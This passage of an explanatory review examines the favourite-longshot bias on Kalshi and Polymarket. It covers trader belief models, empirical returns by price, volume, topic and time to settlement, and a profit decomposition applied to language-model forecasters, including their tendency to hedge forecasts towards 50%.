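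The two choices are equally good at a belief of 38%, where each has an expected gain of 6 cents. The same reasoning applies to NO, and the traders sort themselves as follows:

| Belief about the chance of YES | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | Buy NO immediately at 72 cents |
| 22% to 28% | Post a bid for NO at 68 cents |
| 28% to 32% | Post bids for both sides |
| 32% to 38% | Post a bid for YES at 28 cents |
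| Above 38% | Buy YES immediately at 32 cents |

Takers are therefore the people with the most extreme opinions. They tend to do worse than makers because they are more likely to have overestimated their side, they pay a higher price, and in the period studied only they paid a fee. The gap between a maker's price and a taker's price is also a larger share of the price of a cheap contract than of an expensive one.

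The model allows more than one spread, depending on what traders expect. If they expect others to accept their offers, they post at prices close to the best available and the market is busy. If they expect no one to accept, they post only at much better prices and the market is thin. Bürgi and colleagues therefore treated the chance of finding a counterparty as an input, and searched for the combinations of that chance, the amount of disagreement and β that best reproduced the returns of makers and takers at each price.

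Many combinations of disagreement and matching fitted about equally well, because more of one can offset more of the other. But β was between 0.06 and 0.12 in all of the best-fitting 5% of combinations, and no version with β at zero fitted well. With β at zero, beliefs are right on average, and makers profit from the takers' extreme opinions at every price. They profit most on cheap contracts, where the takers' errors are large compared with what a maker pays. But on Kalshi, the makers who bought cheap contracts lost money. In this model, disagreement can explain why takers do worse than makers, but explaining why both lose on longshots requires a common error.

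This is the best evidence that Kalshi's bias comes from a mistake, but it is a calibration to observed returns and not a measurement of anyone's beliefs. The assumed spread of beliefs is also unrealistic at the extremes. In the preferred version, beliefs have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points whether an event is nearly impossible or has an even chance. For an event with a 3% chance, the average belief is 7.2%, and about a quarter of traders would put the chance below zero. Bürgi and colleagues reply that these traders would buy NO immediately, as other strong pessimists do. Still, the assumption is least plausible for the cheap contracts that produce the largest losses.

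The model also leaves out news that arrives while an offer is waiting. A maker who has bid 5 cents for a contract may find a seller just after the event has become impossible. Some of the makers' losses on cheap contracts could therefore come from cancelling bids too slowly instead of misjudging small chances. But slow cancellation should also hurt makers who bid for favourites, and makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned a small profit.

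### What a price-only trader could collect

A price-only rule can profit whether longshot buyers overestimate small chances or enjoy the gamble. If they enjoy it, they are paying for entertainment, and the trader on the other side collects the money much as a casino does. That profit could last longer than one based on mistakes, because buyers who already know the odds have no error to correct. In Manski's market, too, a trader who shares the crowd's average belief can profit by buying the favourite, as long as the purchases are too small to move the price.

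The other causes leave less profit for a trader. In Shin's model, the bookmaker charges more for longshots to cover losses to insiders, and a trader who sold longshots to anyone would face those losses too. When the buyer's loss comes from a fee, the exchange keeps the money, so the seller doesn't gain it. The late bettors' error becomes visible only when it is too late for anyone to act on it.

A discount for waiting gives the buyer a return, but not necessarily a good one. An average gain of 3% on a favourite is attractive over a week but poor over a year if a savings account pays 4%.

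Risk is harder to classify. Makers on Kalshi who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that investors may regard 2.6% as no more than fair payment for that risk. A trader who divided the money equally among 400 unrelated contracts would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.7%, which makes a 2.6% return look generous. Against this kind of argument, Bürgi and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson, who held that someone who would refuse one such bet should also refuse a series of them. A trading firm may be willing to take the series, but it would have to find hundreds of contracts whose outcomes were unrelated.

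Bürgi and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that nobody had traded the bias away because participants did not know about it. If so, the bias should shrink now that economists have published the figures. Publication should make much less difference if the extra return is a payment for risk or waiting.

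## How large is the bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, and is it larger in thin markets?

Early prediction markets gave little sign of bias in contracts close to settlement. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz reported in 2019 that prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange with limits on stakes and no fees, showed no favourite-longshot bias. Page and Clemen found a bias on the InTrade exchange, but it was in contracts with well over ten days left to run. On Kalshi and Polymarket, which are far larger, buyers of longshots have lost money even in the last days of trading.

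### Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025

Bürgi and colleagues collected the last traded price of 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events, along with earlier prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days. Counting the YES and NO sides separately gave them 313,972 prices. About two-thirds of these were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, extremes where racing offers little evidence about favourites.

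Higher-priced contracts won more often, roughly in line with their prices. Contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees. The average loss shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Above 70 cents, the profit was statistically significant even after taker fees.

Across all prices, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Both averages can be negative, even though before fees every dollar one trader loses goes to another, because they give every contract the same weight regardless of its price. In the earlier example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, YES buyers lose 40% and NO buyers gain 2.1%, so the simple average of the two returns is a loss of 19%. The average return for all Kalshi contracts before fees was similar, at about −20%. That is the return for someone who stakes the same sum on every contract,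 not for traders as a group.

Part of the gap between makers and takers reflects the prices of the contracts they bought. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less, and makers bought 56.5% of those priced at 90 cents or more. Takers also did worse than makers on cheap contracts, for the reasons given in the previous section.

To test the bias formally, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to profit and price. If *q* is the price of a contract and *y* its payoff, both in cents, the line is

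*y* − *q* = α + ψ*q*.

If prices were accurate, the average profit before fees would be zero at every price, so α and ψ would both be zero. A negative α and a positive ψ mean that cheap contracts lose money and expensive ones make money. The regression uses only YES contracts because each NO contract mirrors a YES contract and would add no information.

For the 156,986 YES prices, α was −1.736 and ψ was 0.034, so average profit rose by 0.034 cents for each extra cent of price. On the fitted line, a YES contract bought at 5 cents loses 1.6 cents on average, one bought at 95 cents gains 1.5 cents, and the break-even price is 51 cents.

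The line is only a rough guide at the extremes. At a price of 1 cent, it implies an average loss of 1.7 cents, which is more than the buyer paid. At 5 cents, it implies a loss of 31%, much less than the 60% that buyers lost on all contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Those include contracts at 1 or 2 cents, where a tiny error in the price is large relative to the stake.

### Three answers from Polymarket

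Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They could calculate returns for 561 million purchases, worth $22.5 billion, in contracts that had settled. Contracts priced below 10 cents accounted for 18% of purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent, while those priced at 90 cents or more accounted for 10.5% of purchases and 43% of the money.

Three ways of averaging the returns gave different results for longshots. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and all returns are before fees.

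| What gets equal weight | Purchases below 10 cents | Purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Each contract | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) |
| Each parent event | +4.1% (+1.3 to +6.9) | +0.39% (0.35 to 0.44) |

An invented example shows how the same purchases can produce both a gain and a loss. Suppose an exchange lists ten unrelated questions, each under its own heading, and a seven-candidate election under another. YES costs 8 cents on each of the ten questions and on each of the election's six outsiders. One of the ten questions resolves YES, which returns 1,150%. The leading candidate wins the election, so YES on all six outsiders pays nothing.

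One of the 16 longshot contracts gained 1,150% and the other fifteen lost 100%, so the average by contract is a loss of 22%. When the contracts are grouped into their eleven parent events, one event gained 1,150% and ten lost 100%, so the average by event is a gain of 14%. If buyers spent $100 on each of the ten questions and $1,000 on each of the six outsiders, they spent $7,000 and received $1,250, so the average by dollar is a loss of 82%.

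Similarly, giving each parent event on Polymarket equal weight, instead of each contract, raised the longshot return by 10.3 percentage points. Longshots therefore tended to do worse in events with many contracts, though the relationship was not steady. With each contract weighted equally, longshots lost 34% in events with at least 26 contracts but gained 40% in events with two to five. Weighting events by the money buyers spent on longshots, instead of equally, then lowered the return by 23.4 points, because buyers had spent most on events where longshots did badly.

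The dollar average shows what the buyers' money earned. A trader would have earned roughly the contract average by staking the same sum on every longshot contract, or roughly the parent-event average by staking the same sum across the longshots in each parent event. The choice of average matters less for a trader who wants to buy favourites, because favourites made money under all three.

The dollar average for longshots is uncertain because buyers paid only 1.17 cents per contract on average. At that price a winning contract returns about 85 times the stake, so a few large wins can change the total. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss was 23.8% (interval 12.8% to 34.7%). The evidence that longshots lost money is much stronger between 2 and 10 cents than below 2 cents.

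The direction of the bias depends on the weighting mainly for the very cheapest contracts. Purchases below 5 cents lost 17.9% when weighted by dollar and almost nothing by contract, but gained 8.0% by parent event. Purchases below 20 cents lost money under all three weightings (8.9% by dollar, 14.9% by contract and 4.9% by parent event).

Longshots can also have a negative average return even when they win more often than their prices imply. With each contract weighted equally, they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but their average return was a loss of 6.3%. For example, suppose half the contracts cost 1 cent and win 0.5% of the time, and the other half cost 9 cents and win 10% of the time. On average they win 0.25 points more often than their prices imply. But the first half loses 50% and the second gains only 11%, so the average return is a loss of 19%.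 A study that reports only how well calibrated the prices are could therefore miss large losses among the cheapest contracts.

It is hard to say whether Kalshi or Polymarket has the larger bias, because the two studies calculated the 60% loss on Kalshi and the 6% or 19% loss on Polymarket differently. For Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues took one price per contract per day, counted the buyers on both sides of the trade and subtracted takers' fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used every purchase for Polymarket, counted each trade once and ignored fees.

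### Thin and busy markets

If the bias persisted only because few people were trading, it should shrink as volume rises. To test this, Bürgi and colleagues divided the Kalshi contracts into fifths by the total money traded and fitted the line to the final prices in each fifth. The last two columns below show the results of applying their lines to YES contracts at 5 cents and 95 cents.

| Fifth of contracts by volume | Average volume per contract | ψ | Average profit at 5 cents | Average profit at 95 cents |
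|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $1,500 | 0.045 | −2.2 cents | +1.9 cents |
| Second | $3,000 | 0.039 | −2.0 cents | +1.5 cents |
| Third | $7,000 | 0.032 | −1.7 cents | +1.1 cents |
| Fourth | $17,000 | 0.036 | −1.7 cents | +1.6 cents |
| Highest | $281,000 | 0.032 | −1.5 cents | +1.4 cents |

The bias was somewhat stronger in the thinnest markets. The coefficient was 0.045 in the lowest fifth by trading volume and 0.032 in the highest, a gap of more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But most of the decline had occurred by the third fifth, where volume averaged only $7,000 per contract. The fitted lines imply that buyers of 5-cent contracts lost about 44% in the thinnest markets and still lost about 30% in the busiest, where volume was nearly 200 times as high.

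Contracts with larger trades were not better priced either. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted the contracts by average trade size instead, the coefficient was 0.036 for the fifth with the smallest trades and 0.043 for the fifth with the largest.

They dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of total trading or a final spread of more than 20 cents, so their data don't cover the very thinnest markets. Prices in thin markets can be erratic, but this is unlikely to explain the higher coefficient in the lowest fifth, because random price errors would tend to hide the bias. A contract that is overpriced by chance has a high price and a low profit, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

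On Polymarket the bias was larger in the busier markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted purchases into four groups by the contract's dollar trading volume in earlier months, comparing only purchases in the same category and month. Buyers of longshots lost 28.7% of the money they spent in the group with the most earlier trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three. Buyers of favourites gained 1.27% in the most-traded group and less than 0.5% in the others.

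The paper gives no confidence intervals for these groups, and a few large events could dominate a dollar-weighted average. But it also reports a regression that gave equal weight to each combination of contract, month and price band, and controlled for category, price and duration. In that regression, a doubling of earlier trading was associated with a longshot return about 6 percentage points lower.

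The contrast with Kalshi may partly reflect how the two studies measured trading. The Polymarket ranking ignores the current month, so a contract that opened that month counts as untraded, however busy it is. The least-traded group therefore contains new markets as well as thin ones. Neither study suggests that the bias is confined to thinly traded markets.

### YES and NO contracts

Bartlett and O'Hara analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) and found that people bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. Market makers profit from this, which helps cover their losses to better-informed traders.

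Most Kalshi contracts settle NO. Of the 210,608 contracts described in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), 38% settled YES, as did 24% of the weather contracts. One reason is that many events have several possible outcomes but only one winner.

Bürgi and colleagues' regressions show how much this matters for someone who buys favourites. They fitted separate lines for events with one contract, events with several contracts where more than one can win, and events with several contracts where exactly one can win. A question about whether inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3% or 0.4% belongs to the second group, because inflation above 0.4% would make all three contracts pay out. The table applies their lines to contracts at 90 cents, treating a NO at 90 cents as the other side of a YES at 10 cents.

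| Type of event | Average profit on YES at 90 cents | Average profit on NO at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One contract | +3.5 cents | +0.1 cents |
| Several contracts, more than one can win | +1.4 cents | +1.5 cents |
| Several contracts, only one can win | −0.2 cents | +1.6 cents |

The figures of +0.1 and −0.2 cents are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But in events with several contracts, only one of which could win, the gain came from buying NO on the outsiders rather than YES on the leader. In events with a single contract, it came from buying YES. A rule that buys everything at 90 cents would mix these cases, so its profit would depend on which kinds of event the exchange listed.

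### Differences between topics

Both exchanges list contracts on similar topics, but the ranking of topics by bias differs between them. The Polymarket columns below give the return on purchases under 10 cents, and the Kalshi column gives ψ, which was 0.034 for all contracts together.

| Topic | Polymarket, by contract | Polymarket, by dollar | Kalshi, ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | 0.058 |
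| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | 0.022 (not significant) |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | 0.032 |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | 0.031 |
| Culture or entertainment | −26.5% | −18.8% | 0.020 (not significant) |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% | no separate figure |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | no separate figure |

The bias is clearest in cryptocurrency contracts, where longshots lost money on both Kalshi and Polymarket, whether Polymarket returns are averaged by contract or by dollar. In politics, Polymarket longshots also lost money under both averages, and favourites gained 1.0% by contract and 1.4% by dollar.

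Sports was the main exception. Longshots did not lose money on average, though the interval for the dollar return, −75% to +111%, is too wide to be of much use. Favourites lost 0.23% by contract, with a much narrower interval of 0.17% to 0.29%. This pattern resembles the reverse bias that Angelini and colleagues found on a football betting exchange. Sports made up more than half of the settled contracts on Polymarket, so a trader who bought favourites without regard to topic would have bought many that were slightly overpriced.

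Political contracts on Kalshi appear less biased than others in the table, but Le reached the opposite conclusion. Le combined 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, from a collection that Jonathan Becker had assembled for a study of who gains and loses on Kalshi. For each topic and time before settlement, Le estimated a number *b* that measures how far prices need stretching to match outcomes. Ignoring any general tilt towards YES or NO, a contract at price *p* has a true chance of

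*p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*).

If *b* is 1, prices are right on average. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, which is the favourite-longshot bias. If it is below 1, prices are too extreme, which is the reverse bias. The highest value in Le's table is 1.83, for political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before settlement. At that value, a contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out, and one priced at 10 cents has less than a 2% chance.

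Le also compared prices with outcomes without assuming this formula. At a price of 75 cents, the estimated chance of winning was 89% in politics and 69% in weather. A trader who bought at 75 cents would have gained about 18% on political contracts and lost about 8% on weather contracts.

The two studies of Kalshi differ on politics partly because they select and weight prices differently. Bürgi and colleagues gave every daily price equal weight, and most of their prices were near zero or a dollar. Le excluded prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents and gave more weight to larger trades. In politics, the prices of larger trades were less well calibrated, with *b* at 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts.

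Polymarket's political longshots likewise did much worse when weighted by dollars than when weighted by contracts. This suggests the political bias was greatest where people staked the most money, though a few heavily traded elections could explain the difference. Le also compared large and small trades on Polymarket, but the result was inconclusive after adjusting for the fact that trades in the same market share an outcome.

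### Time to settlement

On Kalshi, prices became more accurate each day as settlement approached, but the bias did not steadily decline. Bürgi and colleagues' coefficient for the bias was 0.038 ten days before a market closed, 0.021 at six days, 0.041 at two days, 0.017 at one day and 0.036 at the final trade. These samples don't all contain the same contracts, because most markets were open for only a day or two. Makers who bought cheap contracts lost much more at the final trade than on earlier days. Bürgi and colleagues compare this with a 2012 study of InTrade by Lionel Page, which found that contracts on losing sports teams were overpriced in the last 15 minutes of a game.

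Le's estimates cover a much longer period and show a clearer pattern. This table gives *b* for Kalshi at four of the nine intervals.

| Topic | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
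| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The bias was generally stronger more than a month before settlement, which fits Page and Clemen's explanation based on waiting. Sports prices were nearly right in the last week but strongly biased more than a month ahead. Polymarket's sports contracts may therefore be free of bias only for bets placed shortly before a game. Political prices were biased at almost every interval, on Polymarket as well as Kalshi, so waiting cannot fully explain the bias in political markets.

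Individual entries in the table are less reliable than the broad pattern. Le estimates that when trades are also grouped by size, about half of the variation in *b* between groups is statistical noise. Le also says that Becker's work and a 2025 study of Polymarket by Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther found informative prices with economically meaningful biases. Those studies did not compare topics and horizons in this way.

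On Polymarket, the effect of time to close again depends on the weighting. Weighted by dollar, longshots bought in the last day before a market's scheduled close lost 10.9%, and the loss rose to 29.9% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe included purchases up to 30 days before the close. Weighted by contract, the return rose from −13.1% to +2.4%.

Weather markets on both exchanges have shown a reverse bias close to settlement. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities, where each event had seven to eleven temperature ranges and only one could win. From December 2025 to May 2026, contracts priced at up to 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the day's temperature peak. Six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by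 about 10 points, so a typical contract at 85 cents won about three times in four.

They then tested both errors on prices from July 2026. Buying NO against the favourites in the last 12 hours returned 55% before fees, though only 20.7% of the purchases won. The sample had just 184 purchases, and the confidence interval for the return ran from about 2% to 103%. Buying NO against longshots one to two days ahead, which is the trade that exploits the usual bias, won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.1%.

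Qiu and Qiu may exaggerate the error in favourites because they count hours back from the temperature peak. If they mean the actual peak, traders could not have known when it would come. On a day when the temperature keeps rising unusually late, the range that seemed likely earlier is more likely to be too low. But Le's Kalshi estimates, which count back from the market's close, also show weather prices that are too extreme in the last two days.

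### Is the bias fading?

Bürgi and colleagues saw some evidence that the bias on Kalshi had weakened, because the bias coefficient ψ fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. But ψ was 0.041 in 2021, 0.023 in 2022 and 0.036 in 2023, so it had already fallen once and risen again. The 2025 figure also covers only four months, during which Kalshi introduced sports contracts and its volume rose sharply.

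The fitted lines for 2024 and 2025 differ mainly at high prices, which the coefficient alone does not show. On these lines, a YES contract at 5 cents lost an average of 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. A YES contract at 95 cents gained 2.8 cents in 2024 but only 0.1 cents in 2025, though the 2025 figure is very uncertain. Buying NO against an unlikely event was therefore about as profitable in 2025 as in 2024, while buying YES on a likely event may no longer have been profitable.

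Polymarket's record extends almost a year further and shows no clear decline. Longshots bought in the first quarter of 2026 lost money by contract, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe call this result provisional because some of the contracts had not settled. When they kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the longshot return by contract rose from -6.3% to 30.7%, so the loss in the full sample came from the more recent contracts. By dollar, longshots lost 24.4% in the older contracts, slightly more than in the full sample.

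## How can a forecaster profit without knowing more than the market?

A trader can make money with a forecast that is less accurate than the market price, as in the earlier example of a 90% forecast for an event with a 60% chance and a price of 50 cents. Gu and colleagues, who gave that example, also prove a general result about such cases. If the trader sizes each bet by a rule described below, then

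expected profit = score advantage + distance from the price − liquidity loss.

The score advantage is how much better the forecast scores than the price, and it is negative if the price is more accurate. The distance term grows as the forecast moves away from the price and is never negative. Liquidity loss here means slippage.

### The formula for one contract

Write *p* for the forecast, *q* for the price and *t* for the true chance. Under the Brier score, the trader buys 2(*p* − *q*) YES contracts, or that many NO contracts if the number is negative. Each YES contract gains *t* − *q* on average, so the expected profit before slippage is 2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*). Multiplying out the squares shows that

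2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = (*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)² + (*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms on the right are the score advantage, because a forecast's expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by its squared distance from the true chance. The last term is the forecast's distance from the price.

In the example, the trader buys 0.8 contracts and earns 8 cents on average. The score advantage is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the distance term is 0.16.

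The left side of the equation shows what profit requires. The forecast and the true chance must lie on the same side of the price, and it does not matter how far the forecast overshoots. Suppose the true chance lies a fraction *k* of the way from the price to the forecast. The two quantities are then

profit = 2*k*(*p* − *q*)² and score advantage = (2*k* − 1)(*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster makes money before slippage if *k*, the share of its disagreement with the price that is right, is above zero. It gets a better Brier score than the price only if *k* is above one half. In the example, *k* is one quarter, so the forecaster makes money before slippage but has a worse Brier score than the price.

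The result holds for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, though each rule has its own bet size and measure of distance. It also covers events with several outcomes, where a forecast that is better overall can still be on the wrong side of one price. In another example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%, and prices of 10, 89 and 1 cents. The forecast is 61%, 39% and 0%, which is poor but closer to the truth overall than the prices. A trader who bets only on the largest disagreement between forecast and price buys the first outcome and loses 5 cents a contract on average. Sizing all three bets by the formula makes money, mostly from buying NO on the second outcome at 11 cents.

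In the classic theory of prediction markets, a forecaster could profit only by being more accurate than the market, because the theory assumed a different kind of exchange, run by an automated market maker. This is a program that always quotes a price and raises it a little with each purchase, so a forecaster who keeps buying until the price matches the forecast pays more for each successive contract. In the Brier version the price climbs evenly from *q* to *p*, and the slippage is exactly (*p* − *q*)². That cancels the distance term and leaves only the score advantage. On this exchange, the trader with the 90% forecast would have paid an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60.

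Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book, which Kalshi also uses. On an order book, slippage depends on the available offers, and a small order may have no slippage at all. Profit is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on today's exchanges than in the classic theory.

### A longshot at 5 cents

The formula applies to the favourite-longshot bias. Suppose a contract has a price of 5 cents and a true chance of 3%, and a forecaster gives every such contract a chance of zero. Under the rule, the forecaster buys 0.1 NO contracts at 95 cents each. They cost 9.5 cents and pay 9.7 cents on average, for a gain of 0.2 cents. Yet the forecast is less accurate than the price, since it is 3 percentage points from the true chance and the price is only 2 points from it.

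The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts, in dollars and before costs.

| Forecast | Bet | Score advantage | Distance term | Expected profit | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 NO | −0.0005 | +0.0025 | +0.0020 | +2.1% |
| 3% | 0.04 NO | +0.0004 | +0.0004 | +0.0008 | +2.1% |
| 4% | 0.02 NO | +0.0003 | +0.0001 | +0.0004 | +2.1% |
| 8% | 0.06 YES | −0.0021 | +0.0009 | −0.0012 | −40% |

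The 3% forecast makes money and has a better Brier score than the market price. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the event could produce it by looking up how often 5-cent contracts have won in the past, finding that the answer is 3%, and lowering every 5-cent price to match. So neither a profit nor a better Brier score than the raw price proves that a forecaster has information about the event. A fairer benchmark would be the price recalibrated in this way.

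The calculation also holds when contracts at the same price have different chances of paying out. Suppose half of the 5-cent contracts have a 1% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who says 3% for all of them scores worse than the price on the second half, but across all the contracts still gains an average of 0.0004 in score and 0.0008 in profit, as in the table.

A forecaster with real information, who could tell the two kinds apart and say 1% and 5%, would double both figures. But an uninformed forecaster who always says zero would make more money, at 0.0020 a contract against 0.0016, because they stake two and a half times as much, though they earn half the return on each dollar. A ranking by total profit would therefore put the uninformed forecaster first.

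*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) makes a related argument about shares and sports bets. A trader can choose which offers to accept, while a market maker has to quote a price for everything. A trader with a worse model can therefore profit if the model's errors differ enough from the market's. The paper proposes training models to be less correlated with the market, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate.

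Both results depend on prices being wrong in a way the trader can exploit. If contracts at every price win as often as the price implies, a forecaster who knows only the price earns nothing on average, whatever the forecasts. The 0% forecast makes money only because 5-cent contracts are overpriced. If they won 7% of the time, the same bet would lose $0.002 on average.

This is a practical risk on Polymarket, where sports longshots did not lose money on average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that the accounts with the strongest past habit of buying favourites earned less than other buyers of favourites. An account with that habit may not earn the average return on favourites, perhaps because better-informed traders choose which ones to sell to it.

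### What the formula shows about 18 models

Gu and colleagues applied the formula to 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. Some of the 18 are the same model with different instructions, distinguished by a letter after the name. For each forecast they had the bid and ask prices at the time and the outcome, so they could calculate what bets of the prescribed size would have returned. They assumed that no bet would move the price, so the liquidity loss is zero and the return is the sum of the score and distance terms.

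The table gives these terms for seven of the models, as a percentage of the money staked. The last column, *k*, is what share of each model's disagreement with prices turned out to be right. Dividing the return by twice the distance term gives *k*.

| Model | Score term | Distance term | Return | Share of disagreement that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | 72% |
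| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% | −7% |

GPT-5.5 (B) is the clearest case of a model profiting even though its forecasts were less accurate than the prices on the bets it would have made. Only about three quarters of its disagreement with the prices was wrong, and the rest produced a return of 16.8% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 33.3%). Four other models also scored worse than the prices and had positive returns, but those returns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All five models that scored better than the prices made money.

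The distance term does not measure how much a model earned from the favourite-longshot bias, because it is positive for any model that disagrees with prices, including those that lost money. It also cannot separate information about a particular contract from a general correction to prices. In the longshot example, both terms are the same for a forecaster who knows that one particular contract has a 3% chance and for one who says 3% for every 5-cent contract.

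Someone who sells 5-cent longshots that win 3% of the time earns only 2.1%, and the betting rule stakes little on them because the forecast can be at most 5 points below the price. The best models' returns are so large that most of the profit must have come from larger disagreements with the market price. Equal bets on every market would have returned only about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 4% for GPT-5.5 (B).

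That does not rule out a general correction of prices, because the bias also affects higher-priced contracts. By Le's estimates, political contracts priced at 75 cents were much too cheap.

Some of the large disagreements with the market were based on information about the event. In January 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether more than 2 inches of rain would fall in Dallas that month. YES cost 98 cents, but Gemini 3 put the chance at 22%. Its written reasoning relied on weather-service records of 0.48 inches so far and a forecast of less than an inch more. It also included the observation that market prices implied a higher chance of more than 3 inches than of more than 2, which is impossible. NO cost 5 cents and won, for a return of 1,900%. A trader exploiting the usual bias would have bought the favourite, YES, instead of this longshot.

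Accuracy and calibration did not reliably predict returns either. In a separate comparison, Gu and colleagues found that seven models with an average calibration error of 2.4 points lost 8.6%, while three with an error of 8.2 points lost 7.2%. The better-calibrated group was also more accurate, but it was wrong more often when it disagreed strongly with the market, and it placed its largest bets in those cases.

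In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found another case in which forecasts were less accurate than the market price but still useful. Their system combines several runs of a language model with news searches. On 1,610 questions about politics, the economy and technology, its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A mixture with one-third weight on the forecasts and two-thirds on the price scored 0.106, better than either alone.

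That one-third weight is the same quantity as *k*, so bets sized by the formula would have made money at those prices before costs. Alur and colleagues conclude that their system adds information to the price. But the system's last step moves every forecast away from 50%. Where prices are too close to 50 cents, as Le found in political markets, mixing in these forecasts would improve the score even if the system had found no news that the market had missed.

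### Do language models hedge or exaggerate?

A forecaster can gain or lose from the favourite-longshot bias without intending to. A model that pushes its forecasts towards 0% and 100% will usually put a longshot's chances below the market price and sell it, while one that hedges towards 50% will put them above the price and buy. In the table of longshot forecasts, the model that forecasts 8% loses 40% of its stake, and the one that forecasts zero gains 2.1%.

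Hedging can also hide real information. A model might perfectly distinguish the two kinds of 5-cent contract described earlier, with chances of 1% and 5%, but add 5 points to every forecast. Its forecasts would be 6% and 10%, so it would buy YES on both kinds, losing 80% of its stake on average on the first and breaking even on the second. Anyone who subtracted the 5 points would sell the first kind, leave the second alone and make a profit. A winning or losing record therefore doesn't show whether a model has event information.

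Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge, often giving 60% to an event whose true chance is more like 85%. If the price were 75 cents, a trader using that forecast would buy NO and lose 10 cents a contract on average, even though the evidence favoured YES.

In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 had to forecast whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It estimated a chance of more than 99% for any given week, but lowered its forecast for the month from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". If a contract on the record surviving had cost 98 cents, that one-point cut would have led o3 to buy the longshot, a bet that the record would be broken. Alur and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes from training on human ratings, and found that changing the instructions did little to fix it.

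They correct it in the system's last step, called extremising. This step uses the formula Le used to stretch market prices, with *b* set to √3 (about 1.73), close to Le's highest estimate. It turns 60% into 67%, 10% into 2.2% and 5% into 0.6%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the step improved the Brier score of forecasts averaged over ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

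A system that copied the market price and then extremised it (moved it closer to 0 or 1) would sell every longshot and buy every favourite. Its trades would depend on price alone, even though its developers had added the extremising step only to correct the model's caution. It would do well in political markets and badly where prices are already too extreme, as Qiu and Qiu found them to be for weather contracts in the last hours.

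The improvement on ForecastBench is weaker evidence about longshots than it looks, because most of it came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Small errors near zero barely affect the Brier score, so the test could not show whether 5% forecasts should be 0.6%. Some of the apparent caution may also come from averaging ten differing forecasts, since the average is less extreme than many of them. The same correction improved the forecasts of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, so hedging is not unique to language models.

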